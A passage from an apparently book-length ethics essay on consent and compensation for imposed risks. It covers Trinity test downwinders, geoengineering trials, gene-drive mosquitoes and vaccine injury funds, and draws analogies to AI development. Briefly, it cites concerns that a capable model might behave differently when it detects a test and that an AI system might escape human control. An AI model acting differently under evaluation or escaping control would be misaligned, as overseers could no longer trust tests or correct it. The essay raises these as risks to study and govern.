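The Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026) sets out the current rules. A downwinder receives a single payment of $100,000. To qualify in New Mexico, she must have spent at least a year in the state between 24 September 1944 and 6 November 1962 and later developed one of 19 kinds of cancer. If she has died, the money goes to her spouse, children, parents, grandchildren or grandparents, in that order, and if none of them is alive, nobody receives it. The deadline for claims is 31 December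 2027.

A claimant does not have to prove that fallout caused her cancer, which would be impossible in almost every case. This makes claims simpler, but the rules match actual exposure poorly. Someone who moved to New Mexico in 1955 can qualify, while a child who was there on the day of the test but spent only ten months in the state cannot. Families of people who died early may also struggle to prove the diagnosis. They can ask officials to check the state's tumour registry, but its records are complete only from 1973, according to New Mexico Political Report's *Downwinders have a new way to apply for compensation* (2026).

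The US Department of Justice's *AWARDS TO DATE 02/27/2026* (2026) lists 4,789 downwinder claims under the new law, with 755 approved and none denied. KRWG's *New Mexicans receive first $100K payments under radiation exposure law* (2026) reports that by April the department had received nearly 9,100 downwinder claims and paid $118.2 million. These figures include downwinders in states other than New Mexico. In November the department's *Justice Department Surpasses $1B In Awards Under Reauthorized Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2026) announced that awards to all groups, including uranium workers and people who had lived near radioactive waste, had passed $1 billion. The department had approved more than 14,000 of over 67,000 claims.

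### What the payment can repair

In real terms, a New Mexican now receives less than a Utah downwinder who was paid in 1990, when Congress offered $50,000, or about $120,000 in 2025 dollars. Gabe Vasquez, one of New Mexico's representatives, wants to raise the payment to $150,000 and keep the programme open for another 15 years.

For a death that fallout did cause, $100,000 is less than 1 percent of the $11.8 million used above. But the payment can look generous when averaged over everyone who qualifies. If at most 0.25 percent of ordinary solid cancers in the state are due to Trinity, the same $11.8 million implies less than $30,000 for an average fatal case. Because nobody can tell which cancers the fallout caused, a flat payment gives money to many people it never harmed and far too little to those it killed.

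Neither compensation nor public acknowledgement can reach the dead. A daughter may deserve compensation for growing up without her father, but it would be for her loss, not his. Public acknowledgement may matter more here than money because it corrects an official account that left these families out for decades.

The programme also does not pay everyone whom the government failed to ask. A Justice Department official described it as "partial restitution" for people whom the government had put at greater risk of disease for the sake of national security. But it pays nothing to a rancher who breathed the fallout and stayed healthy, although he bore that risk too.

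### War and secrecy as a defence

A defender of the test could say that consent was impossible in wartime. The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first, and a public consultation would have revealed the plan to the enemy.

This defence was weaker by July 1945. Germany had surrendered in May, and Japan was nowhere near having a bomb. The hope of ending the war with Japan sooner was still a reason to hurry, and it might justify some danger to American civilians. It could hardly justify a risk of killing everyone, including the people the war was meant to protect. Compton reportedly took the same view, saying he would rather accept defeat by the Nazis than run that risk.

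Officials did not ask the ranchers because the test was secret, but they could have moved nearby families away for a few weeks under a pretext. The bomb was no longer secret three weeks after the test, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima. By then, about five-sixths of the radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid, had decayed, but officials could still have told residents what had happened, tested their water and watched for illness.

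After Trinity, the government prepared for more tests. Reines's *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb*, written at Los Alamos, reviewed the evidence on fallout to help decide whether further tests would be acceptable, given their possible effect on American lives and property. The government exploded 100 bombs above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962. A wartime emergency cannot excuse those tests, or the decades in which New Mexicans received no payment.

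AI developers similarly argue that if they paused, a less careful company or a hostile state would overtake them. But they can't appeal to secrecy. On 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström finished his essay on whether the company should release it. An outsider could discuss the decision in advance, so OpenAI could have consulted people about it.

A government can also restrain competition between companies in its own country by holding them all to the same rules. Rivalry between states is harder to control, and it gives the defence more force when the danger is that an enemy will use AI as a weapon. It does little to justify building a system that might escape everyone's control, because such a system could kill the winners of the race along with the losers. If a country does face an emergency, its government should say so and take responsibility for the decision,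 because a company that profits from the race is badly placed to declare the emergency itself.

### A question that physics could answer

Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that fully understanding such risks would take more research. It released the model anyway. In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that before building a highly advanced AI, companies should calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of it.

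Compton's colleagues had a much easier question to answer than AI developers do. They knew which laws governed the reaction, and where they lacked measurements, they could assume the worst and still get a reassuring answer. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an advanced AI will behave, and developers rely mainly on tests. Häggström objects that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a capable model might behave differently when it detects a test. Researchers also kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release.

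Even in physics, such a calculation can be wrong if it omits a possible reaction. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. The actual force was 15 million tons, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout reached islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, none of whom had agreed to the test.

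## Geoengineering and modified mosquitoes: can a community consent for its members?

If the US government had given up secrecy before the Trinity test, it could have asked nearby ranchers about the fallout one by one and moved anyone who objected. Researchers can't do this when they scatter particles in the upper atmosphere to dim the sun, or release modified mosquitoes in a village, because the intervention affects people who object as well as neighbours who agree. They can seek only collective consent, which binds members of the group who object. Harvard scientists called off a flight in Sweden after critics complained that they had not sought such consent. A malaria project in Burkina Faso spent years seeking it from villages, and the national government later shut the project down.

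### A balloon flight from Kiruna

Geoengineering is the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. One version, called stratospheric aerosol injection, would use aircraft to spread fine particles about 20 kilometres up to reflect some sunlight back into space. Clark (2023) explains that this would cool the planet overall but would not restore the climate from before the warming. The effects might differ between regions, and the oceans would still become more acidic.

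Researchers at Harvard planned a small outdoor test called the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. A balloon with propellers would carry instruments into the stratosphere and release up to 2 kilograms of a mineral dust such as calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk. It would then fly back through the roughly kilometre-long plume to measure how the particles scattered light and changed the air chemistry.

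The team first wanted to test the balloon without releasing particles, in June 2021, from a space centre near Kiruna in northern Sweden. Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and Russia. In February 2021 the Saami Council, a federation of Saami organisations from four countries, wrote to Harvard's advisory committee together with three Swedish environmental groups. They complained that the planners had made an agreement with the Swedish Space Corporation without talking to the Saami or the Swedish public. They also warned that solar geoengineering could have catastrophic consequences, and said there was no acceptable reason to carry out the project in Sweden or anywhere else.

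The committee advised the team to postpone the flight until it had consulted people in Sweden, and the team agreed. The flight never took place. In March 2024 Harvard announced that Frank Keutsch, the chemist who led the project, was no longer pursuing it.

The flight would have put the Saami in almost no danger, since the balloon would have released nothing. But Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, reports an argument that research needs justification too, because it creates interests and institutions that push towards full use. If that is right, everyone who would live under a dimmed sun had a stake in SCoPEx, though hardly anyone was at risk if each experiment is judged on its own. As with driverless cars, who is affected depends on what one treats as a single decision. Whatever the risk, the Saami also had a claim to a say in how outsiders used their homeland.

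Later experiments have met similar resistance. In June 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, voted to end a University of Washington test that sprayed sea-salt particles from a retired aircraft carrier, although the city's consultants had found no measurable health risk. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced funding for several small outdoor trials and promised to consult people nearby before any of the experiments began.

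### Four signatures in Bana

Target Malaria, a research consortium supported by the Gates Foundation, hopes to suppress malaria mosquitoes with a gene drive. A gene normally passes to about half of an animal's offspring, but a gene drive raises that share to nearly all of them. Suppose that every offspring of a carrier inherits the drive, and that carriers breed as well as other mosquitoes. If a share *q* of eggs and sperm carry the drive in one generation, the share in the next is

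1 − (1 − *q*)²

because only a mosquito that received an ordinary gene from both parents can pass one on. Starting from 0.1 percent, the drive would pass one half after ten generations and reach 98 percent after twelve. A real drive would probably spread more slowly. In the version that NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* describes, carrier females become unable to lay eggs, and whole populations have collapsed in laboratory cages.

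The project began with a much more limited release of about 6,400 sterile modified males, along with some 8,500 unmodified mosquitoes, on 1 July 2019 in Bana, a village in western Burkina Faso. The modified males had no gene drive and could not pass on their modification. Researchers wanted to learn how long they survived and how far they flew. The release could not reduce malaria, so any risk the villagers accepted would be for the sake of later research, as with healthy volunteers in an early drug trial.

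*Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* explains that existing guidelines reject individual consent for releases of modified mosquitoes, because residents cannot opt out, but do not say how to seek a community's agreement. In *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso*, Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure they and other project staff devised for seeking it.

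The researchers first held 35 interviews and 15 group discussions to learn how Bana made decisions. The village has about 130 family compounds, and its main ethnic group, the Bobo, has no strongly centralised authority. The researchers drew up a list of possible representatives, checked it with women, young people and ethnic minorities, and presented it to a meeting of the whole village. They also had to reconcile a local tradition of trusting a person's word with their own need for a written record. In 2018 the chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council signed a form as the village's representatives.

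Individuals could refuse to let researchers collect mosquitoes in their homes, which involved spraying insecticide, but they could not refuse the release itself. Pare Toe and colleagues report that no villager raised this, and that people seemed to put the group's decision ahead of individual ones. Villagers may have been content with this, or may have seen no point in asking for a right that nobody could grant.

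Four months before the release, interviewers visited every household and usually questioned its head. Of 148 people who answered, 143 agreed to the research and 138 said the mosquitoes were not dangerous. Many people agreed to something they could not fully explain. Only 76 of 126 could describe the release of males that would have no offspring, although the others knew that the mosquitoes were genetically modified. (The article gives this share as 56 percent, but 76 of 126 is 60 percent.)

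The survey is also weak evidence about wives and younger adults, since it mostly reached heads of households. In 2017, auditors had interviewed women, young people and minorities separately, and these groups supported the choice of representatives. However, two of the three auditors worked for Target Malaria. Pare Toe and colleagues acknowledge that the audit was an internal check and could not guarantee that the village's decision met ethical standards.

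### The government's halt in 2025

Six years later the project moved on to fertile males whose offspring are almost all male, again without a gene drive. Target Malaria says it obtained permits from the biosafety and environmental agencies in July 2025, approval from an ethics committee, and the agreement of the villages concerned. It released about 16,000 males in Souroukoudingan on 11 August, according to *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025).

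A week later the authorities told the project to suspend its work, and police raided the institute that ran it, sealing offices and laboratories. On 22 August the research ministry ended all the project's activities in the country. Staff killed the mosquitoes still in the laboratory, and a government team sprayed insecticide in Souroukoudingan to kill those already released.

The ministry's announcement gave no reasons, according to Seneweb. UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* later reported that the authorities had cited biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. A coalition of civil society groups had campaigned against the releases for years. Pulselive Kenya's *Why Burkina Faso has shut down Bill Gates-backed anti-malaria project* also points to the politics of the military government, which took power in a coup in 2022 and has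 tried to reduce foreign influence.

Nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild. Target Malaria hopes to run a field trial by 2030 in an African country where malaria is common. Researchers in Uganda are studying fertile males in a closed facility, and the project is also surveying insects and consulting communities in Ghana.

### Hansson's case against informed consent for groups

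In 2006, Hansson argued that informed consent works badly when people face a risk together. Others had proposed extending it from medicine to engineering, land use and business, and he gave three reasons why this would fail.

Nobody can identify the affected group precisely enough. Unlike a surgeon, who knows her patient, the builder of a factory can't list everyone who will breathe its smoke. Sterile mosquitoes live for only days, so they expose a fairly definite group of people. A gene drive could cross borders, and reflective particles would affect everybody, including people not yet born.

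Informed consent also gives each person a veto, which Hansson considers unrealistic for a project that affects many people. If 1,000 people each have an independent 1 percent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. In Bana, five of the 148 people surveyed did not say they agreed. If each had held a veto, the release might not have happened.

Hansson's most important objection is that informed consent asks people to accept or reject a proposal that someone else has already prepared. He cites the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote in 1793 that a public should first discuss the principles, then narrow the possibilities to a few, and then choose. Informed consent involves people at the last stage, when there may be only one proposal left. The villagers of Bana had more influence than this over the procedure. They helped design how they would agree,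 and the team staged a play because they asked for other ways to learn about the release. But they did not choose between modified mosquitoes and other ways of fighting malaria. Ali Tapsoba, a spokesman for the opposing coalition, called for "safe alternatives" instead.

Hansson allowed that a company might still obtain informed consent from its own customers and employees. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016) examine these relationships in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, a study of nanomaterials. They argue that the validity of consent depends partly on how much the risk-bearer relies on the person imposing the risk, how close they are personally, and whether they share interests. These factors also matter in a village like Bana, where frequent meetings brought researchers and residents closer. But the project also trained 43 young villagers to collect mosquitoes, which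 gave people who valued that work a reason not to oppose the project.

### Weighted votes, wider debate and local custom

In 2009 the philosopher Jukka Varelius answered the objection about vetoes by arguing that collective informed consent need not give everyone a veto, though it sometimes should. In other cases, he thought, each person's power over the decision should match her stake in it. Suppose a project would slightly benefit 100 people and ruin one person's health. If each small benefit counts as 1 and her health as 200, her refusal outweighs their agreement, even though she would lose an ordinary vote by 100 to one.

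For Varelius, agreement would be sufficient if the balance of votes, weighted by what each person stands to lose, favoured the project. He also thinks that people whose interests a decision infringes have a claim to compensation, even if paying it is inefficient. It is difficult to decide what each interest is worth, because whoever assigns the weights can settle the result in advance. The weights would also make little difference if a technology could kill everybody, because everyone would have roughly the same thing to lose and the system would be close to one person, one vote.

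Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, responds more directly to the complaint about finished proposals. A patient who consents to an operation has usually already accepted medicine's aim, which is health, and medicine's account of the risks. With a new technology, people often dispute both the aim and the risks. Opponents of 3G phone masts in the Netherlands, for example, said the masts served only luxury. Asveld concludes that decisions about technology need a wider public debate than medical consent does, including about whether anyone needs the product. But she would give each individual less authority over the result, because experts may judge the size of a risk better than laypeople.

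On Asveld's account, it would be enough for people to debate both the aims and the risks before others decided. This would meet much of Hansson's third objection, but it would not require consent. Harvard could have had a long and respectful discussion with the Saami and still have launched the balloon without their agreement. Asveld also says that she takes existing practices as given, and leaves open whether they should change to respect individuals more fully.

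Wong does not name any form of consent as sufficient. He thinks express consent is impossible to collect from the whole world. He also thinks we cannot infer consent from people's acceptance of some other technology, because geoengineering involves uncertainties that no earlier choice covered. Hypothetical consent is easier to claim, but people with different ideas of a good society may not accept the conditions under which it is supposed to hold. Wong thinks the choice among these forms depends on one's political ideals. Someone who believes in direct participation will want express consent, while someone who favours representative democracy may think it enough that people accept the institutions that decide.

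He therefore describes two approaches. One is to defend a political ideal first and then adopt the form of consent that follows from it. The other is to start from the technology and from what the affected people themselves believe about legitimate authority. The second approach suits Bana, where the researchers built on existing customs. It works less well for a technology that affects people who disagree about authority. Even in a village, custom may favour older men over the women and migrants who must also follow it.

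### Who belongs, and who speaks for them

A group can consent on behalf of its members but not on behalf of outsiders, so it must include everyone whom the act exposes to more than a trivial risk. The release of sterile male mosquitoes in Bana came close to meeting this condition because sterile males produce no offspring. The fertile males released in 2025 could pass on their modification for some generations, so neighbouring villages had a stronger claim to be asked for their consent.

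*Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* (Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants could not agree on a definition of "community" for gene drives, partly because nobody yet knows how far the mosquitoes would spread. Target Malaria helped to organise the workshop. Some participants suggested a looser form of agreement, perhaps through local authorities, for areas where researchers would only monitor the insects. But if the gene drive itself is the danger, a resident of such an area may face as much risk as someone at the release site.

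Participants also thought that communities should help draw their own boundaries. This is circular on its own, because someone has to decide who takes part in drawing them. A national or regional body that covers every plausible boundary could decide this provisionally and hear appeals from people left out. SCoPEx failed this condition because its planners had not identified any group that had to agree. The boundary for full-scale use of reflective particles is simple because it contains everyone, but no existing institution represents everyone.

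The group must also choose its own representatives, and members with little power must be able to challenge the choice. Bana largely met this condition through the separate discussions and the village meeting, although the project seeking consent also organised the process. Harvard had not asked anybody to speak for the Saami. The Saami Council did so on its own initiative, but it is a federation of organisations, and Sweden also has an elected Saami parliament, so the council might not have had the authority to consent for every Saami. Objecting that nobody had asked the Saami required much less authority.

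The same distinction helps with Burkina Faso. An unelected military government is a doubtful representative, whether it permits a release or stops one. Stopping the 2025 release needed less justification, because doing so exposed nobody to a new technology and the mosquitoes would not have protected anyone from malaria that year. The defence would be weaker if a government blocked a proven treatment, because people who had agreed to it would go on dying of the disease.

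### How many must agree, and what objectors keep

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an important defence of democracy relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. With 101 voters who are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. But the villagers of Bana learned most of what they knew about the release from the same project, so a mistake in its explanations could have misled them all. Also, being probably right about the danger does not give a majority the authority to impose it.

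That authority is easier to defend when a group makes many small decisions together, and a bare majority may be enough, since people who lose one vote may win the next. The required majority should be much larger for a grave or irreversible risk, because the losers may have no later vote in which to recover. If the harm would fall on an identifiable minority, its members should have to agree separately. Otherwise a large enough majority could do to them what Congress did to Nevada. On the survey figures, Bana would have passed a demanding test, with 97 percent in favour of a small and temporary risk. The four signatures do not show how many people agreed, and SCoPEx never got as far as measuring support.

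Singh (2019), in *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, asks what researchers owe people who refuse or are never asked. Thizy and colleagues propose that objectors should be able to state their case and help shape the procedure, so that they can accept it even if they dislike the result. Some will reject both the procedure and the result. They should at least keep the right to refuse any separable part of the project, as Bana's residents could refuse collection in their homes. They should also keep a minimum level of safety that no majority can give away, and a claim to compensation if they are injured. Bana's complaints procedure and ethics committee oversight gave objectors some protection, but did not provide payment for bearing a risk they had rejected.

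Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, argue that others may override a refusal of solar geoengineering when those who refuse are the main contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis. This argument would not have defeated the Saami Council's objection, since the Saami are too few to be major emitters. The argument is more plausible against a rich industrial country, but many of that country's citizens emit little. Responsibility for warming is also a better reason to make a country cut its emissions or pay for the damage than to expose its people to a new danger. Even a justified override would not mean that everyone else under the particles had consented.

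### Taking agreement back

A patient can change her mind before an operation, and a volunteer can leave a medical trial. A group should also be able to withdraw its agreement, particularly since that agreement binds people who never agreed. Thizy and colleagues say that communities should have repeated opportunities to change the terms or end the arrangement. They also discuss independent monitoring, without which villagers would depend on the researchers to tell them when something had gone wrong.

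Sterile mosquitoes meet this condition easily. Bana could have refused any further release, and the modified males would soon have died out. In Souroukoudingan, the national government withdrew permission, and it could still send a team to kill many of the insects. A gene drive that spread through a wild population might be impossible to remove. Under the formula above, nearly every mosquito could carry the drive by the time a village changed its mind after a year, or about twelve mosquito generations.

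Reflective particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so people could in principle stop using them. But if greenhouse gases had built up in the meantime, a sudden stop would bring much of the postponed warming within a decade or so, and later generations might not dare to use their right to withdraw. Publishing an AI model's weights is more like releasing a gene drive, because nobody can recall the copies and the chance to withdraw ends at release. In such cases the group has to consent in stages, beginning with tests that it can still undo, and consent to one stage should not count as consent to the next.

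## Vaccine injury funds: compensation without proof of fault

When a community accepts a risk on behalf of its members, one of them may be injured even though nobody did anything wrong. Vaccines are the most familiar example. Very rarely, a vaccine that was made and given properly still does serious harm. Since 1988 the United States has paid people with such injuries from a public fund, without requiring them to prove negligence. Some legal scholars have proposed similar arrangements for injuries from AI.

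### The lawsuits and the tax

In the late 1970s and 1980s, sensational television programmes alarmed American parents about the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, and many families sued. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a review by the health policy organisation KFF, explains that some manufacturers then left the market and the others raised their prices, which threatened the supply of childhood vaccines. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. The programme made it easier for families to get paid and protected manufacturers from most lawsuits.

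The money comes from a tax on vaccines. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA, 2025), which helps run the programme, gives the rate as 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. A flu shot is therefore taxed at 75 cents, and a shot against measles, mumps and rubella at $2.25. The trust fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025, and that year it earned more from interest than from the tax.

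An official table lists 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine and how soon after vaccination the symptoms of each must begin. Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, must begin within four hours. If a claimant's injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government can defeat the claim only by proving that something else probably did. For any other injury, the claimant must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it.

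Awards cover medical costs and lost earnings, with no overall limit, but the Act caps compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000 and sets the payment for a death at $250,000. The programme also pays reasonable legal fees, usually even when the claim fails, and lawyers may not take a share of the award.

### A claim from filing to payment

Suppose a pharmacist gives a woman a flu shot too high in the shoulder. The pain starts that evening, and months later she still can't lift her arm above her head. Since 2017, the table has included this kind of injury when the pain begins within 48 hours. She must also show that the effects lasted more than six months or required surgery in hospital, and she must file within three years of the first symptom.

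She files a petition against the health secretary, not the pharmacist or the manufacturer, in the US Court of Federal Claims. The court assigns the case to one of eight special masters, officers who act much like judges. Medical staff at the health department review her records, and if they agree that her injury fits the table, the government concedes and the two sides negotiate the amount. She might receive $90,000, made up of $6,000 for treatment, $14,000 for lost wages and $70,000 for pain. Once she accepts, the trust fund pays her and pays her lawyer separately.

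The department might instead doubt her account, perhaps because she did not mention the pain to a doctor until three weeks after the shot. The special master could then hold a hearing, but a settlement is more likely. About 60 percent of successful claims end in a settlement, in which the government does not admit that the vaccine caused the injury.

If she loses, she can ask a judge to review the decision and then appeal. She can also reject the result and sue in an ordinary court, but in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court held that the Act bars any claim that a manufacturer should have designed its vaccine more safely. A claim about a contaminated batch could still go ahead.

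### Totals, delays and recent changes

People had filed 30,096 petitions by 1 August 2026, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). The programme had decided 26,670 of them and compensated almost exactly half of those. Claimants had received about $5 billion and lawyers another $650 million.

The even split between successes and failures is misleading because the programme dismissed more than 4,300 claims in 2011 and 2012, mostly from families who believed that vaccines had caused autism, after it found no credible evidence for the link. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) counts 1,713 decisions between June 2024 and November 2025, about 85 percent of which led to compensation. Although Congress designed the programme for children, adults filed 94 percent of the new petitions.

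Few vaccinations lead to a successful claim. HRSA reports about one successful claim per million doses distributed from 2006 to 2024, but its own figures of 11,050 awards for 5.65 billion doses give a rate of nearly two per million.

A decision takes two to three years on average, although the Act set a target of 240 days. KFF reports that petitions averaged 466 a year in the decade to 2014 and have averaged 1,238 a year since, while the law still allows only eight special masters.

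Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, accused the programme of corruption in 2025, without giving evidence, and promised to overhaul it. In January 2026 he removed at least four members of the programme's advisory commission, according to *RFK Jr. Revamps Commission That Advises on Vaccine Injury Program*, which cites STAT. He can propose changes to the table, but he must by law consult the commission and then allow 180 days for public comment. In October 2026 the table still covered 14 injuries. That month Kennedy began a wider effort to document health problems after vaccination. The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* describes this effort as apparently part of his attempts to sow doubt about vaccines.

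Members of Congress have proposed opposite remedies. The *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* (2025) would remove the manufacturers' protection from lawsuits. A bipartisan bill of July 2026 would keep and enlarge the programme. It would raise the tax and the limits on awards, provide at least ten special masters and give people five years to file, according to *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett. The office of Rep. Lloyd Smucker, the other sponsor, gives the new limit as $600,000. That is still less than $250,000 in 1986 after adjusting for inflation, which comes to over $700,000 today.

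### The Covid-19 programme

People who believe that a Covid-19 vaccine injured them must use a different programme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 2005 for products used in public health emergencies. Officials at the health department decide these claims without a judge or a hearing. The programme does not pay for pain and suffering or legal fees. Claimants have one year to file. Because there is no table of presumed injuries for Covid-19, each must show with "compelling" evidence that the product directly caused the harm.

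HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) lists 14,152 claims filed over Covid-19 vaccines, treatments and other products up to 1 June 2026. The programme had decided 7,407 of them, found 109 of those eligible (1.5 percent) and paid 60. Most of the rejected claims failed without a ruling on the injury, 2,633 because they were late and 2,944 because medical records were missing. Of the 1,566 claims decided on the injury itself, about 7 percent succeeded.

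Even that is a small fraction of the older programme's success rate. The claims may have been weaker on average, but the rules also made them harder to prove. The payments were usually small too. By March, the programme had paid 81 claims of all kinds since 2010, 60 of them below $10,000, according to KFF. The largest payment was $5.9 million.

A government that urges people to take a new vaccine quickly, partly to protect others, has at least as strong a duty to people injured by that vaccine as to people injured by an established one. Officials plan to propose a table of presumed Covid-19 injuries in November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. The Doggett and Smucker bill would move the pending vaccine claims into the older programme.

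### New Zealand's general accident scheme

Under a 1972 law, New Zealand replaced most personal injury lawsuits with a public scheme that covers nearly all accidents, including those at work, on the road and at home. Injured people do not have to show which product caused their injury. According to the philosopher Carl Cranor in *Protecting early warners and late victims*, the benefits include treatment, rehabilitation and up to 80 percent of lost earnings. Employers, workers and vehicle owners pay levies to fund the scheme, and taxes cover people without earnings. In return, an injured person generally gives up the right to sue for compensation.

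The scheme also covers injuries from medical treatment. Until 2005, New Zealand required proof that a health worker had made an error for some of these injuries. A patient still has to show that the treatment caused the injury and that the injury was not an ordinary consequence of the treatment or of her illness.

Eligibility depends mainly on whether an accident or a disease caused the disability. A man who loses the use of his legs in a fall receives most of his former wages, but if a stroke had caused the same disability, he would have to rely on ordinary welfare benefits. Cranor calls the exclusion of illness a serious shortcoming because toxic chemicals can cause diseases that look natural. The vaccine programme has narrower criteria, so it excludes even more people with the same needs.

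### Who should bear the loss

In *Compensation for Research Injuries*, the health lawyer Wendy Mariner sets out the moral case for such funds, writing about volunteers in medical trials. Most of the benefit of a successful trial goes to other people, while the volunteer bears the risk. Mariner argues that if the volunteer is hurt, fairness requires those who benefit to share the loss.

The argument applies to contagious diseases in much the same way, because a vaccinated child is less likely to infect a newborn or a cancer patient. American states require many vaccinations for school, and some parents would not have agreed to them otherwise, which gives those parents a stronger claim to compensation than volunteers have. The argument applies less well to tetanus, which does not spread from person to person, although the programme covers that vaccine too.

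A volunteer's consent to a risk does not remove the need for compensation if things go badly. An opponent could say that she has no further claim because she accepted the risk freely, and that paying her fails to respect her choice. Mariner replies that agreeing to a physical risk is different from agreeing to pay for its consequences. A volunteer may consent to a small chance of paralysis without also consenting to lose her house over the medical bills. She may not have understood the risk, and nobody can knowingly accept a danger that researchers have not yet discovered.

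The vaccine tax only partly shares the loss among everyone who benefits from vaccination. Vaccinated people or their insurers probably bear most of the tax through the price of the dose. Those who refuse vaccination pay nothing into the fund, though they still gain some protection from their neighbours' immunity. General taxation would come closer to sharing the loss among all who benefit.

### What the fund depends on

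Vaccine injuries are unusually easy to compensate because a medical record normally shows which vaccine a person received and when. Cranor warns that establishing exposure would cause many disputes with environmental chemicals, since people rarely know what they breathed or drank years ago. The injury also has to be recognisable. A doctor can identify anaphylaxis within minutes, but a slightly higher rate of a common cancer appears only in statistics.

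Even with vaccines, the presumed cause can be wrong. The programme paid many early claims for brain damage after the whooping cough vaccine. In 2006 Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients with severe epilepsy and brain disease that doctors had blamed on vaccination, and found that 11 had a mutation in the same gene. The vaccine may have triggered the first seizure in some of these children, but the underlying disease was genetic. Presuming the cause means paying some claims by mistake so that other families avoid years of litigation. If officials added common conditions to the presumed injuries without good evidence, the money could run out. At the 2025 average award of about $138,000, the whole trust fund would cover roughly 34,000 claims, and claims for lifelong care would cost far more than the average.

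The fund also needs a reliable source of money and a public reason for accepting the risk. The tax provides the money even if a manufacturer goes bankrupt. The programme covers a vaccine only after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has recommended it for routine use in children or pregnant women, so government experts, rather than the seller, have judged that the benefits justify the danger. Without that judgement, a fund would make the public share losses from a risk that a company took for its own profit.

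### Weaker deterrence, low awards and no finding of fault

A manufacturer that pays the same tax however many people its vaccine injures has less financial reason to make the vaccine safer. Lawsuits normally provide that reason. They also let claimants demand a company's internal documents, which is how the public learned much of what asbestos and lead companies had known. Vaccine makers still have reason to be careful because regulators monitor reports of injuries and can refuse or withdraw a vaccine's licence. But a new technology with weak regulation would lack that protection.

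Congress could keep more of the deterrent by charging each manufacturer according to its record, as insurers do with employers for workplace injuries. Mariner proposes shielding research sponsors only when they have not been negligent. Carelessness is not part of the risk a volunteer agrees to. After *Bruesewitz*, the vaccine programme protects manufacturers more than Mariner's proposal would protect sponsors, because a family cannot sue even over a negligent design.

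The fixed limits are hard to defend when the trust fund holds enough to cover nearly 15 years of expenses. The family of a child who dies receives $250,000, about a fiftieth of the $11.8 million value of a statistical life used earlier for hazard pay. No-fault schemes often pay less per injury so that they can pay more people, but inflation has cut the real value of this award by about two-thirds since 1986, a reduction Congress never openly chose.

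Some families want an official account of what went wrong as much as they want money. The programme's settlements do not include one, but a separate investigator could provide it, as the National Transportation Safety Board did after Uber settled privately with Elaine Herzberg's family. Payment would not have to wait for the investigation, and a finding of fault would not depend on whether the victim could afford to refuse a settlement.

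### Proposals for AI

In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Søren Holm, Catherine Stanton and Benjamin Bartlett (2021) argued that AI systems that advise doctors strengthen the case for compensating injured patients without proof of fault. When a doctor follows a generally reliable system, both the doctor and the developer may have acted reasonably, so an injured patient could have nobody to sue successfully. In a no-fault scheme, a public body or an insurer would pay patients injured by treatment. A patient would still have to show that the treatment, rather than her disease, had harmed her.

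In a 2017 resolution on robots, the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider a broader scheme of compulsory insurance, with a fund for victims whom no insurance covered. Manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who paid into a compensation fund might have their liability limited in return. Under the strict liability rule the resolution discussed, a victim would have to prove the damage and a causal link to the robot's harmful behaviour, but not negligence.

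More recent measures mostly assign liability without creating a fund. The European Union's revised product liability rules apply to products sold after 9 December 2026 and explicitly include software. The manufacturer must pay if a defective product causes harm, and the injured person need not prove carelessness. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the injured person shows that it is likely. But an AI system that makes occasional mistakes is not necessarily defective, so some victims would still receive nothing. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would similarly let people sue developers over defective AI products.

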